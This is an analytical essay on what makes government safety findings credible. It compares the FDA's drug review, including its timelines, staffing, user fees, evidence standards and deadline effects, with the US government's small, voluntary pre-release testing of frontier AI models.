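# What drug, aircraft and bank regulation suggest about credible government testing of frontier AI

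## What makes a government safety finding credible

Governments review some products and firms for safety before the public depends on them, and most people accept the result without checking it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design meets airworthiness rules. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, decides how much capital large banks must hold to survive a severe recession and keep lending. More recently, the US government has begun to test frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the best performance available), though on a much smaller scale.

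The FDA puts far more effort into reviewing a new drug than the US government puts into testing a frontier AI model. In *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the FDA estimated that a standard review of a new drug costs it about $2.8 million and takes ten months. Even at $300 an hour, that pays for more than 9,000 hours of staff time. For AI developers that opt in, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for up to 30 days of government access before the developer shares the model with selected partners. The order authorizes no licensing requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government had renamed CAISSI by November 2026, does much of the testing. It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US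 center for AI safety* (2026), which is roughly the cost of three and a half standard drug reviews. Would a finding of "safe" from such a review be credible, and if not, what is the review missing?

A safety finding is a public body's stated conclusion that a product, design or firm does or does not meet a safety standard. It matters mainly to people who cannot redo the work. Patients take the drug, airlines buy the aircraft, investors leave their money in the bank, and foreign governments choose between accepting the American conclusion and running their own review. A finding is credible to the degree that it gives these people good reason to change their estimate of the danger. The review must therefore have a high detection rate, which is the chance that it catches a serious problem if one exists. Outsiders also need grounds for thinking that the rate is high and that the agency reported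 what it found. People may believe findings that are not credible, because they can go on trusting an agency for years after its reviews have become poor.

### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure people depends on how many dangerous products the review misses. If 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous and every safe product passes, a review that detects 90% of the dangerous ones lets 10 through. Of the 910 products that pass, 10 are dangerous, so by Bayes' rule a product with a pass has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. A review that detects only 30% lets 70 through. Then 70 of the 970 products that pass are dangerous, and the chance is about 7.2%. It was 10% before any review, so a pass from the weaker review is only slight evidence of safety.

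In general, if p is the share of products that are dangerous and d is the detection rate:

chance that a passed product is dangerous = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

The rule is simpler in odds, because a pass multiplies the odds of danger by the miss rate, 1 − d. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 90 after a pass in the 90% review and 7 to 90 after a pass in the 30% review. The same gain in detection therefore lowers the odds more when detection is already high. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining odds tenfold, while going from 30% to 39% cuts them by about an eighth.

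| Detection rate | Risk after a pass, if 10% of products are dangerous | Risk after a pass, if 50% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The last column is there because audiences start with different estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks half of all new products in a field are dangerous will still put the risk at 9.1% after a product passes a good review, a level few people would accept in a drug or an airliner. Frontier AI has no agreed starting figure, so a review has to be very good before sceptics and optimists reach similar estimates.

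The calculation also shows how suspicion weakens a finding. Suppose a listener accepts that the testers catch 90% of dangerous products but thinks that their superiors would turn one failure in three into a pass. Of the 90 dangerous products caught, 30 would then pass. Together with the 10 that the testers missed, that makes 40 dangerous products among 940 passes, or 4.3%. For this listener, a pass is no more reassuring than one from an honest review that catches 60%. Critics of CAISI have a similar worry. Two former officials said that the center had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, and ABC News described fears that its findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Even if nobody alters a result, an outsider who cannot rule that out has to trust the findings somewhat less.

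All of this takes the evidence as given, but Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, formally model where it comes from. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows a product's true quality, though the firm has the better estimate. The firm can run up to two public experiments, each at a cost, before it submits the product or gives up. The regulator then accepts or rejects any product submitted, and it requires somewhat higher quality than the firm would.

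That disagreement generates the information. Suppose the firm's private experience amounts to 4 successes in 10 trials, an expected quality of 0.40, while the regulator requires 0.41, so the product cannot be approved without further testing. One success in a public experiment would raise the estimate to 5/11, about 0.45, which meets the requirement and gives the firm a reason to pay for the experiment. A weaker product that starts from 3 in 10 needs two successes (5/12, about 0.417). This example is simplified, because in the full model the regulator never sees the private record and has to infer it from the firm's behavior and the results. But it shows why a firm tests more when the regulator can veto its product than it would otherwise.

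Carpenter and colleagues also show that approval reduces buyers' uncertainty, so buyers use more of the approved products and switch more readily to better ones, even if approval does little for average safety. The result depends on experiments being unbiased and visible to everyone, with outcomes the firm cannot foresee. The model also leaves out many of the costs of regulation. It is useful here because it isolates the powers that matter. The regulator must be able to compel tests before a product enters the market, and to keep the product out.

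### Five measures of a review

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and described auditors by their independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. These traits may determine the detection rate and outsiders' confidence in it, but the paper did not measure whether the audits worked, so its list is a framework drawn from earlier research, not a tested result. A slightly different list is more useful for comparing government reviews: staff and skill, access to data, review time, the standard of evidence, and the power to demand information or refuse approval. Independence is not listed separately because a reviewer who depends on the applicant or on a politician can go wrong on any of the five.

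A review team can find only what someone on it knows how to look for. In AI testing, much of the skill is in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing power to draw out the most a model can do. A weak team will rate a model's capability as low when a stronger team would have found something dangerous. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* offers weak evidence of this. It reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and none found by CAISI, which has less than a third of AISI's staff. But developers choose what to publish, and Transformer also reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington. If so, CAISI is limited more by the size of its staff than by their skill.

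Limited access restricts what even a skilled reviewer can find. If a serious defect shows up in one test record out of ten, and the reviewer sees a single record chosen at random, the chance of detecting it is at most 10%. If the applicant chooses the record, the chance may be zero, and outsiders who know about the arrangement will assume it is. Access to AI models also varies in depth. It may mean black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box testing, in which the evaluator can also study its internal workings. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in white-box testing when the risk is critical, and they think this could require hundreds of public employees in a large jurisdiction.

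Unusually direct evidence on the effect of review time comes from patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual American patent examiners as they were promoted. Each step up in pay grade cut the hours an examiner had for an application by 10 to 15%, so those at the highest grade had about half the time of those at the lowest. The results suggest that having less time leads examiners to grant patents they should reject. A patent is not a safety finding, but the same mechanism applies to any review in which somebody has to search for a reason to say no. An agency can make up for a short review clock (the time between receiving the evidence and the decision deadline) by assigning more people. When the FDA compresses a ten-month review into six, it assumes that the cost rises in proportion, to about $4.7 million.

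The standard of evidence sets what someone has to show, and how firmly, before a product can pass. A lax standard lowers the detection rate, and a secret one leaves outsiders guessing at it. An outsider who thinks a review is equally likely to catch 90% or 30% of unsafe products has to average the miss rates of 10% and 70%, which comes to 40%. That gives a remaining risk of 4.3%, the same as for the listener who suspected tampering.

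American AI testing has this problem. The executive order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, those governments would have to rely almost entirely on what the US government tells them.

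Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed results can show an attacker how to misuse a model, and test material that leaks into training data spoils the test. Neither concern prevents the government from publishing the standard a model has to meet or letting a qualified outsider check the scoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the case for outside checking. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the models that the scheme covers and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers, which take no money from the developers, as assessors.

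Legal power also makes a finding more credible. An agency that can demand information gets the unfavorable files as well as the favorable ones, whereas under a voluntary scheme the firm with the most to hide has the most reason to withhold them. US testing before release rests on agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described in May. The power to refuse approval matters too. It keeps a product off the market once reviewers have found it dangerous and, as in the model of Carpenter and colleagues, makes the firm pay for tests. CAISI has no such power. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

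Washington can block public access to a model. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, 2026, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which was voluntary only in a loose sense. The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but these events are not in doubt. However, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the Anthropic decision, according to Transformer. A refusal that does not depend on test results shows that officials have power, but it gives nobody a reason to think that the next model released without objection has passed any test.

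### False clearance and needless refusal

The arithmetic above assumed that every safe product passes, but in practice reviewers make mistakes in both directions. They give false clearances, which find something acceptable when it is not, and needless refusals, which turn away something acceptable. Suppose the 90% review also refuses one safe product in five. Then 720 safe products and 10 dangerous ones pass, and the risk after a pass is 10/730, or about 1.4%, hardly worse than before. But the review now refuses 180 safe products along with 90 dangerous ones, so two refusals out of three are needless.

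When the evidence is fixed, a stricter standard leads a reviewer to approve fewer unsafe products but reject more safe ones, and a looser standard does the opposite. More staff, better data or more time can improve the evidence and so reduce both mistakes. A person can therefore support giving a regulator more resources without supporting a stricter standard.

Reviewers feel a false clearance more keenly than a needless refusal. A false clearance produces identifiable victims and often an inquiry into who signed the approval. A needless refusal also harms people, such as patients who would have recovered on a drug that never reached them, but most of them will never know it. The applicant complains, but everyone expects applicants to complain. Carpenter and colleagues model this imbalance as a margin that the regulator subtracts from a product's expected quality before comparing the result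 with zero. They suggest reading the margin as what a society afraid of a safety disaster would demand.

Whether rushed reviews lead to false clearances or needless refusals depends a good deal on what happens if the reviewer does not finish. US patent law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time without finding a ground for rejection has to grant it, and rushed examiners grant bad patents. A drug company bears the burden of proof, so its product stays off the market while the review is unfinished. On paper, the American arrangement for frontier AI works like the patent office. The developer is free to go ahead when the 30 days are over, even if the testers have not finished.

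## How the FDA reviews a new drug

A company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people in the United States and again, usually years later, to sell it there. In between, the agency comments on the company's trial plans while the company can still change them, so reviewers have usually had a say in what evidence the application to sell the drug contains.

### Before the application

To get the first permission, the company files an investigational new drug application with its animal toxicity results, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. The trial can start if the FDA does not object within 30 days, whereas the company cannot market the drug until the FDA approves it. Reviewers can impose a clinical hold, before or after a trial begins, if they think that volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. The hold stops the trial until the company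 has dealt with the problem.

Trials normally come in three phases. Phase 1 tests doses on a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 uses larger "pivotal" trials to try to prove the benefit. By the end of phase 2, companies should discuss how they intend to prove the benefit, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). At that point the company can still change the comparison treatment, the number of patients and the endpoint, which is the outcome that will count as success. If a company compares its drug with a treatment that doctors no longer use, reviewers can't make up for the missing comparison later, however good their review.

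An early agreement also stops the company from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing a conventional statistical test. If the company could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report only the best one, a useless drug would have about a 40% chance of passing on at least one of them.

After the trials, the company and the review team meet again, generally at least two months before submission, to agree on what a complete application will contain. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, which the agency negotiated with the drug industry, lets a company send a few minor items up to 30 days late, such as updated data on how long the drug keeps. The full report of a phase 3 trial must arrive with the application.

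### From submission to decision

The FDA spends the first 60 days deciding whether the application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to file it if it isn't. The company may insist on filing over protest, but it then loses its scheduled meetings with the reviewers, and they will generally ignore anything it sends later. By day 74, the FDA sends the company a list of the problems it has noticed and a timetable.

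For a new active ingredient, the review clock starts on day 60. The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of that date and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority review is for drugs that would be a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. (Companies can also skip ahead with special vouchers.) Counting from submission, the main dates work out roughly as follows:

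| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on filing | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Letter on early problems | By day 74 | By day 74 |
| Late-cycle meeting, if there is no advisory committee | By month 9 | By month 6 |
| Advisory committee, if there is one | By month 10 | By month 6½ |
| Target date for a decision | Month 12 | Month 8 |

If the applicant submits a major new study or analysis, the FDA can extend the target date by three months, once in each round of review. Except in rare circumstances, it should do so only if the new material could lead to approval in that round. The extension is meant to save applications that might otherwise be rejected, so reviewers cannot get one simply because they want more time to look for problems.

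A project manager runs the timetable, and specialists divide up the evidence:

- Physicians read the clinical trials and weigh the benefits against the harms.
- Statisticians check whether the trial design and the analysis support the claimed effect.
- Toxicologists study the animal results for dangers that short human trials would miss, such as cancer or birth defects.
- Clinical pharmacologists examine how the body absorbs and clears the drug, whether the dose is right, and which other drugs might interfere with it.
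- Chemists and microbiologists ask whether the factory can make the same pure, stable product every time.
- Drug safety staff consider what could go wrong in ordinary use and what the company should monitor after approval.

Each specialist writes a primary review, and a supervisor writes or signs a secondary one. The team tries to finish both before the late-cycle meeting, where it tells the applicant about any serious deficiencies. A team leader then combines the findings from each discipline, and a senior official signs the decision. When the FDA approves a new active ingredient, federal law requires it to publish the main review documents within 30 days, so outsiders can read any objections in the reviewers' own words. The documents include a summary that notes disagreements within the team and how the agency resolved them.

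FDA reviewers can check a company's summary of a trial against the patient data. Regulations require the company to submit data on individual patients from its main trials, along with the full case record of every patient who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event. Companies now send most of the data as standardized electronic files, so an FDA statistician can re-run the company's analysis and then try different assumptions.

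Suppose, for example, that 200 patients take a drug and 200 take a placebo. In the drug group, 150 patients finish the trial and 90 of them improve, which is 60%. In the placebo group, 190 finish and 95 improve, which is 50%. The company reports a ten-point advantage among patients who finished. But 50 people dropped out of the drug group and only ten out of the placebo group, perhaps because the drug made them ill. If the statistician counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the success rates are 45% for the drug and 47.5% for the placebo, so the drug's advantage disappears. A reviewer who had only the 60% and 50% figures could not have done this calculation. The FDA gives heavy dropout as an example of a flaw that can disqualify even a randomized, blinded trial.

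Re-running an analysis does not help if someone made up the records. Every application must therefore list all the clinical sites and factories involved, and inspectors visit some of them. At a clinic, they compare the submitted data with the original patient files. At a factory, they check the equipment, the records and the production process.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows FDA inspectors to enter drug factories at reasonable times and, for prescription drugs, to examine records, processes and controls, though not most financial and pricing data. FDA regulations also require companies and trial doctors to let the agency read and copy trial records. Refusing an inspection is itself an offense. The FDA cannot force a factory in another country to admit inspectors, but it can withhold approval and block imports, so foreign manufacturers have a strong reason to let them in.

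For some drugs, the FDA also calls an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's reviewers in public and usually vote. The agency does not have to follow their advice. It has lately been avoiding these meetings, according to *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), an article in the advocacy group Public Citizen's newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills. This may not make the reviews much worse, but outsiders lose one of their few chances to watch a debate over the evidence before the FDA decides.

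At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which turns down the application and lists what is wrong with it. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, which starts a new review clock of two or six months depending on how much has changed. The FDA refused Ryoncil, a cell therapy made by Mesoblast, twice before approving it. The agency's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 (which ended that September) records the refusals after 8.0 and 6.0 months of review and the approval after a further 5.4. The whole process took 58.6 months, and the application was back with the company for 39.2 of them. The FDA refused Forzinity, from Stealth BioTherapeutics, after 15.5 months. The company resubmitted three months later, and the FDA approved the drug 1.1 months after that. Dates alone cannot show whether the evidence had improved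 or the agency had changed its mind.

The FDA often refuses applications in the first round of review. Of those filed in fiscal year 2024, it approved 76% of the priority ones and 68% of the standard ones in that round, on preliminary figures. Applicants therefore have good reason to believe that the agency is willing to refuse them. But these rates do not measure how well reviewers detect dangerous drugs. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA too often refuses drugs that it later approves, and names factory problems as a leading cause. The Chamber lobbies for business and would prefer fewer refusals. Still, a drug refused over a faulty production line and approved a year later may have been safe and effective all along, so its first refusal does not show that reviewers catch bad drugs.

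### What a review takes

FDA staff spent an average of 7,849 hours reviewing each application for a new active ingredient or a biologic (a product made from living material, such as a vaccine or an antibody). That is about 3.8 person-years of full-time work, at 2,080 hours a year. Other new drug applications, many of them for new forms of known drugs, averaged 2,922 hours, or 1.4 person-years. The FDA calculates both averages over three years by dividing the hours staff reported by the number of applications received.

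The whole program cost $1.76 billion in fiscal year 2025, at an average of $236,465 per full-time equivalent, which implies a staff of about 7,400. At any given moment, most of them were doing work other than reviewing new active ingredients. For submissions received in fiscal year 2024, the program completed 3,691 reviews of all kinds and 12,770 other tasks, such as meetings and replies to companies. It also oversaw ongoing trials and monitored drugs already on the market.

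The hours may therefore understate the work behind a decision. At $236,465 per FTE, 7,849 hours cost about $0.9 million, well below the FDA's estimate of $2.8 million for a standard review. The two figures must cover different things, and the larger one probably includes more of the work that applications share. That $2.8 million would pay for about 12 FTE, so a reasonable estimate for one new drug is 4 to 12 person-years of skilled work, done by people who can consult thousands of colleagues. At the same rate, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for about 42 FTE, with nothing left for computing power.

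### Who pays for it

User fees from the companies under review covered $1.36 billion, or 77%, of the $1.76 billion. Congress first authorized these fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 and has renewed them every five years. By law, they add to the money Congress appropriates and cannot replace it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that the FDA's average review took more than 29 months in 1992, and that 70% of new medicines reached patients in other countries first. Median approval times are now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, and about 70% of new medicines get their first approval in the United States. The Chamber gives the fee program all the credit, which is probably too generous, since much else changed in 30 years. But the fees did speed up reviews by paying for more reviewers. Andrew Kish, an official in the FDA's drug center, recalled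 at a 2025 meeting that the agency had backlogs of overdue applications before the fees, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

One objection is that an agency that depends on companies' fees will be reluctant to rule against them. A reviewer may never think about fees while reading a trial report, but the managers who hire and promote reviewers have to.

Defenders of the system can reply that the fees do not reward approval. A company owes its application fee when it submits, whatever the outcome. A formula in the law sets the total to collect each year, and the FDA sets individual fees to reach it, so approving one more drug does not enlarge the budget. The performance goals also commit the agency to "review and act" on time, which it can do by either approving or refusing a drug.

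This deals fairly well with the suspicion that companies buy individual decisions. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that they influence the terms on which reviewers work. The fees lapse unless Congress renews them, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry. The resulting review goals all concern how quickly the agency acts, and none concerns how often its decisions turn out to be right. An industry that pays three-quarters of the bill has, unsurprisingly, bargained for speed and predictability. Whether this changes decisions is hard to establish. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* describes research suggesting that outside influence on approvals is difficult even to measure. (Deadlines are easier to study, because they have dates.)

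A new round of bargaining is nearly over. In August 2026 the FDA published a proposed agreement for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that it leaves the goals for reviewing applications unchanged. Both of the main drug industry associations support the agreement, and one of them, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, described itself as "a lead industry negotiator".

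Several of the changes concern the quality of reviews. Companies could mark a trial plan as pivotal and get priority for their questions about it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). They could discuss their factories with the FDA three to six months before applying, and meet again if an inspection went badly, with a possible three-month extension to fix the problem. If factory faults do cause many refusals, these meetings should reduce needless ones without weakening the standard for the drug itself. An outside contractor would also study first-round reviews to find ways of reducing avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions, but its task does not include reducing false clearances.

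The law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports that the proposal would cut the program's base revenue slightly, by $48.3 million, mostly because it assumes administrative savings. The proposal also reserves funds to bring the agency's staffing back to its fiscal year 2025 level after losing people. Companies that run at least one early trial in the United States would pay half the usual application fee. That discount is unrelated to how much work an application takes to review, and shows how a fee can come to serve other political purposes.

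The FDA must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027, and its current authority to collect fees expires on September 30. An agency official said in November the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

### What counts as proof

From 1938 to 1962, manufacturers had to show only that their drugs were safe. After two years of hearings on misleading claims and high prices, Congress also required them to show by "substantial evidence" that their drugs work. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect.

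A trial is adequate and well-controlled if it can separate the drug's effect from everything else that makes patients better or worse. Some patients recover by themselves, so the trial needs a control group for comparison. Others feel better because they expect to, or look better to a doctor who knows what they took, so the trial conceals who got which treatment. Random assignment keeps doctors from steering healthier patients toward the drug. The trial also needs a reliable endpoint and a sound method of analysis.

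Besides requiring substantial evidence that a drug works, the FDA must find that its benefits outweigh its risks. This second judgment has no conventional pass mark. The FDA can accept side effects in a drug for a fatal cancer that it would not accept in a sleeping pill.

The law uses the plural "investigations", and for decades the FDA took this to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own. The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) explains the reasoning. By convention, a trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would produce a result at least as favorable no more than 2.5% of the time. Such a drug therefore passes one trial 1 time in 40, and passes two independent trials 1 time in 1,600 (40 × 40).

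The value of a second trial depends on how many of the drugs tested are useless. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 drugs work and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. One trial then passes 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about one in five of the drugs that pass is useless. If drugs must pass two trials, 81 good drugs get through and, on average, about half of a useless one, which brings the useless share below 1%. But nine good drugs that passed the first trial fail the second. If half of the 1,000 drugs work, only 2.7% of those that pass a single trial are useless, so adding a second trial brings much less improvement.

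The figure of 1 in 1,600 assumes that the company ran only two trials. A company that tested a useless drug five times would have about a 12% chance of at least one success, and could then present only that trial. The FDA can prevent much of this selective reporting, because companies need its permission to run trials in the United States and reviewers can ask what became of them. The FDA says that one favorable study among several similar failures is not persuasive without a strong argument for discounting the failures.

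The calculation also accounts only for chance. If patients can guess from the side effects who is taking the drug, two copies of the same trial may both go wrong in the same way. Two trials of different designs protect better against this, and they make it harder for one dishonest or unusual clinic to decide the outcome.

### One trial by default

In 1997 Congress confirmed that the FDA may accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", meaning support from some other source. For years the agency treated this as an exception. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the normal requirement (*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biologics.

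Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial reduces false successes, by their count from 250 in 10,000 inert substances to 6. But they argue that companies no longer test substances more or less blindly. Researchers often know how a drug acts on a disease, and can see its effects on the body before patients live longer or feel better, so more of the drugs that reach a pivotal trial should work. Each pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. Reviewers with only one trial to examine could look more closely at whether it has a proper comparison group and a meaningful endpoint. Prasad and Makary also note that even four trials will give misleading results if their design is bad enough.

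That last point is true but adds little to the paper's case. Replication can't fix a badly designed trial, but it still reduces the risk that a well-designed one succeeded by chance. The argument about biology is stronger. It depends on how reliably laboratory science identifies drugs that work, which surely varies between diseases. The paper itself says that the FDA may ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism is vague or its endpoint is short-term or indirect.

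Dropping a trial also reduces what the FDA learns about safety. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is close to 3/n. If there are no cases among 3,000 patients, the FDA can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With 1,500 patients, the limit is about 1 in 500. A side effect that never appeared in the trials could thus harm up to about 1,000 of a million users in the first case and 2,000 in the second. Prasad and Makary paired their change with a plan to collect more data after approval, which may catch such harms, but only after patients have begun to suffer them.

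The new policy changed practice less than the announcement suggested. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. From 2017 on, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one, a trend Kaplan finds worrying. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial with supporting evidence. He added that many of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the two-trial standard by themselves. A single trial can match that standard's false success rate of 1 in 1,600 if it is big enough and its threshold is strict enough.

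Much of the criticism concerned how the change was made. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether anyone besides the two authors had been consulted, and called it dangerous for a two-page editorial to transform drug review. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer center for many years, said that the change and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Worst Pills, Best Pills asked whether an opinion article was official policy or only the view of two officials who would eventually leave their posts, as both since have.

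In June 2026 the FDA followed up with the draft guidance, which is considerably more careful and describes two ways to get approval with one trial. The first combines an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as earlier trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or trials of similar drugs. The second is for companies that have only early-phase evidence to add. Their trial must be "highly persuasive", which typically means a large and varied group of patients, an endpoint such as death or irreversible harm, little missing data, and consistent results across different groups of patients.

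The FDA warns that the usual 1 in 40 threshold may let through too many useless drugs when scientists do not understand the disease or the drug well, so a single trial may have to meet a stricter threshold. It may accept a looser threshold when a disease is deadly or rare, or has no other treatment, because wrongly refusing a drug does more harm in those cases. It can still recommend a second trial, for instance if the first left out age groups that would use the drug or was too small to judge safety.

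The change of default could still matter in a close case. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the burden may shift to the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The change also makes the standard harder for outsiders to check, because they can count trials themselves but have to trust experts to judge whether confirmatory evidence is strong enough.

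Each of the FDA's recent decisions may have been defensible, but together they make it hard to predict what the agency will accept. In March 2026 it approved leucovorin for a rare brain condition based on published case reports and its own literature review, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. In the eight months to March it also turned down about 20 drugs for rare diseases. It refused to review a new flu vaccine, then reversed itself within days.

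In late August the FDA still labeled the guidance "Not for implementation". The agency still had no permanent commissioner in November, when RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that the midterm results might complicate the nominee's confirmation.

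## Drug review under deadlines and staff losses

Since 1992 the FDA has reviewed drugs under deadlines, and in 2025 it lost many of its staff. Neither change altered what the law requires a company to prove, so both give some evidence of how a shortage of time or staff affects reviews.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Before 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. The user-fee program set target dates and put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk if the agency missed too many of them. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) examined 1,034 new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. Among priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the chance was about eight times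 as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold from the month-six level. Before the fee program there was no peak in month six. Standard drugs had a peak in month 12 until 1997, when the deadline moved to ten months and the peak moved with it. There is no medical reason for drugs to become approvable on that schedule, so the deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions.

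It is harder to tell whether the deadlines made the decisions worse. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined drugs approved between 1993 and 2005 and counted those that later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label. They found such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

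Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, replied that the data contained errors, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted the study had missed "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. He put his raw data online.

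These percentages come from very few drugs, about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second. The original 3% would have been about seven drugs, so a handful of missing warnings was enough to raise the ratio between the groups from about three to nearly five. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

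A more serious doubt is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them may still be waiting when the deadline approaches. Suppose haste does no harm, but 2% of easy drugs and 30% of difficult ones later run into serious problems. If difficult drugs make up 45% of approvals near the deadline and 10% of the rest, about 15% of the first group and 5% of the second will have problems, as in the corrected study. However, this explanation is weakened by the fact that "the rest" includes drugs approved after the deadline, which should include some of the most difficult ones.

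The 2011 paper tried to address this problem by adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. For approvals from 1993 to 2007, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, enough to raise a 5% risk to about 15%. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues also compared these drugs with drugs approved after similarly long reviews before the FDA had deadlines, and they report that the differences remained. This comparison is probably their best answer to the worry about difficult drugs, although drug safety monitoring also changed between the two periods.

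They suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when the staff may have settled whether the drug works but still have to decide what its label should warn about and how doctors should manage the risks. Evidence from advisory committees suggests that these discussions suffer when a deadline is close.

Nardinelli was not persuaded. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a formal comment on the paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said that it left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors. With cleaned data and their own choice of controls, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also knows its own records well. However, a real effect can easily miss statistical significance when the events are rare.

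Later research has mostly found a link between deadlines and safety problems, though a weaker one. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (*JAMA*, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of them had at least one new safety event, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.90 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. There were 61 black-box warnings and 59 FDA safety communications but only three withdrawals, so any precise estimate of how deadlines affect withdrawals is doubtful.

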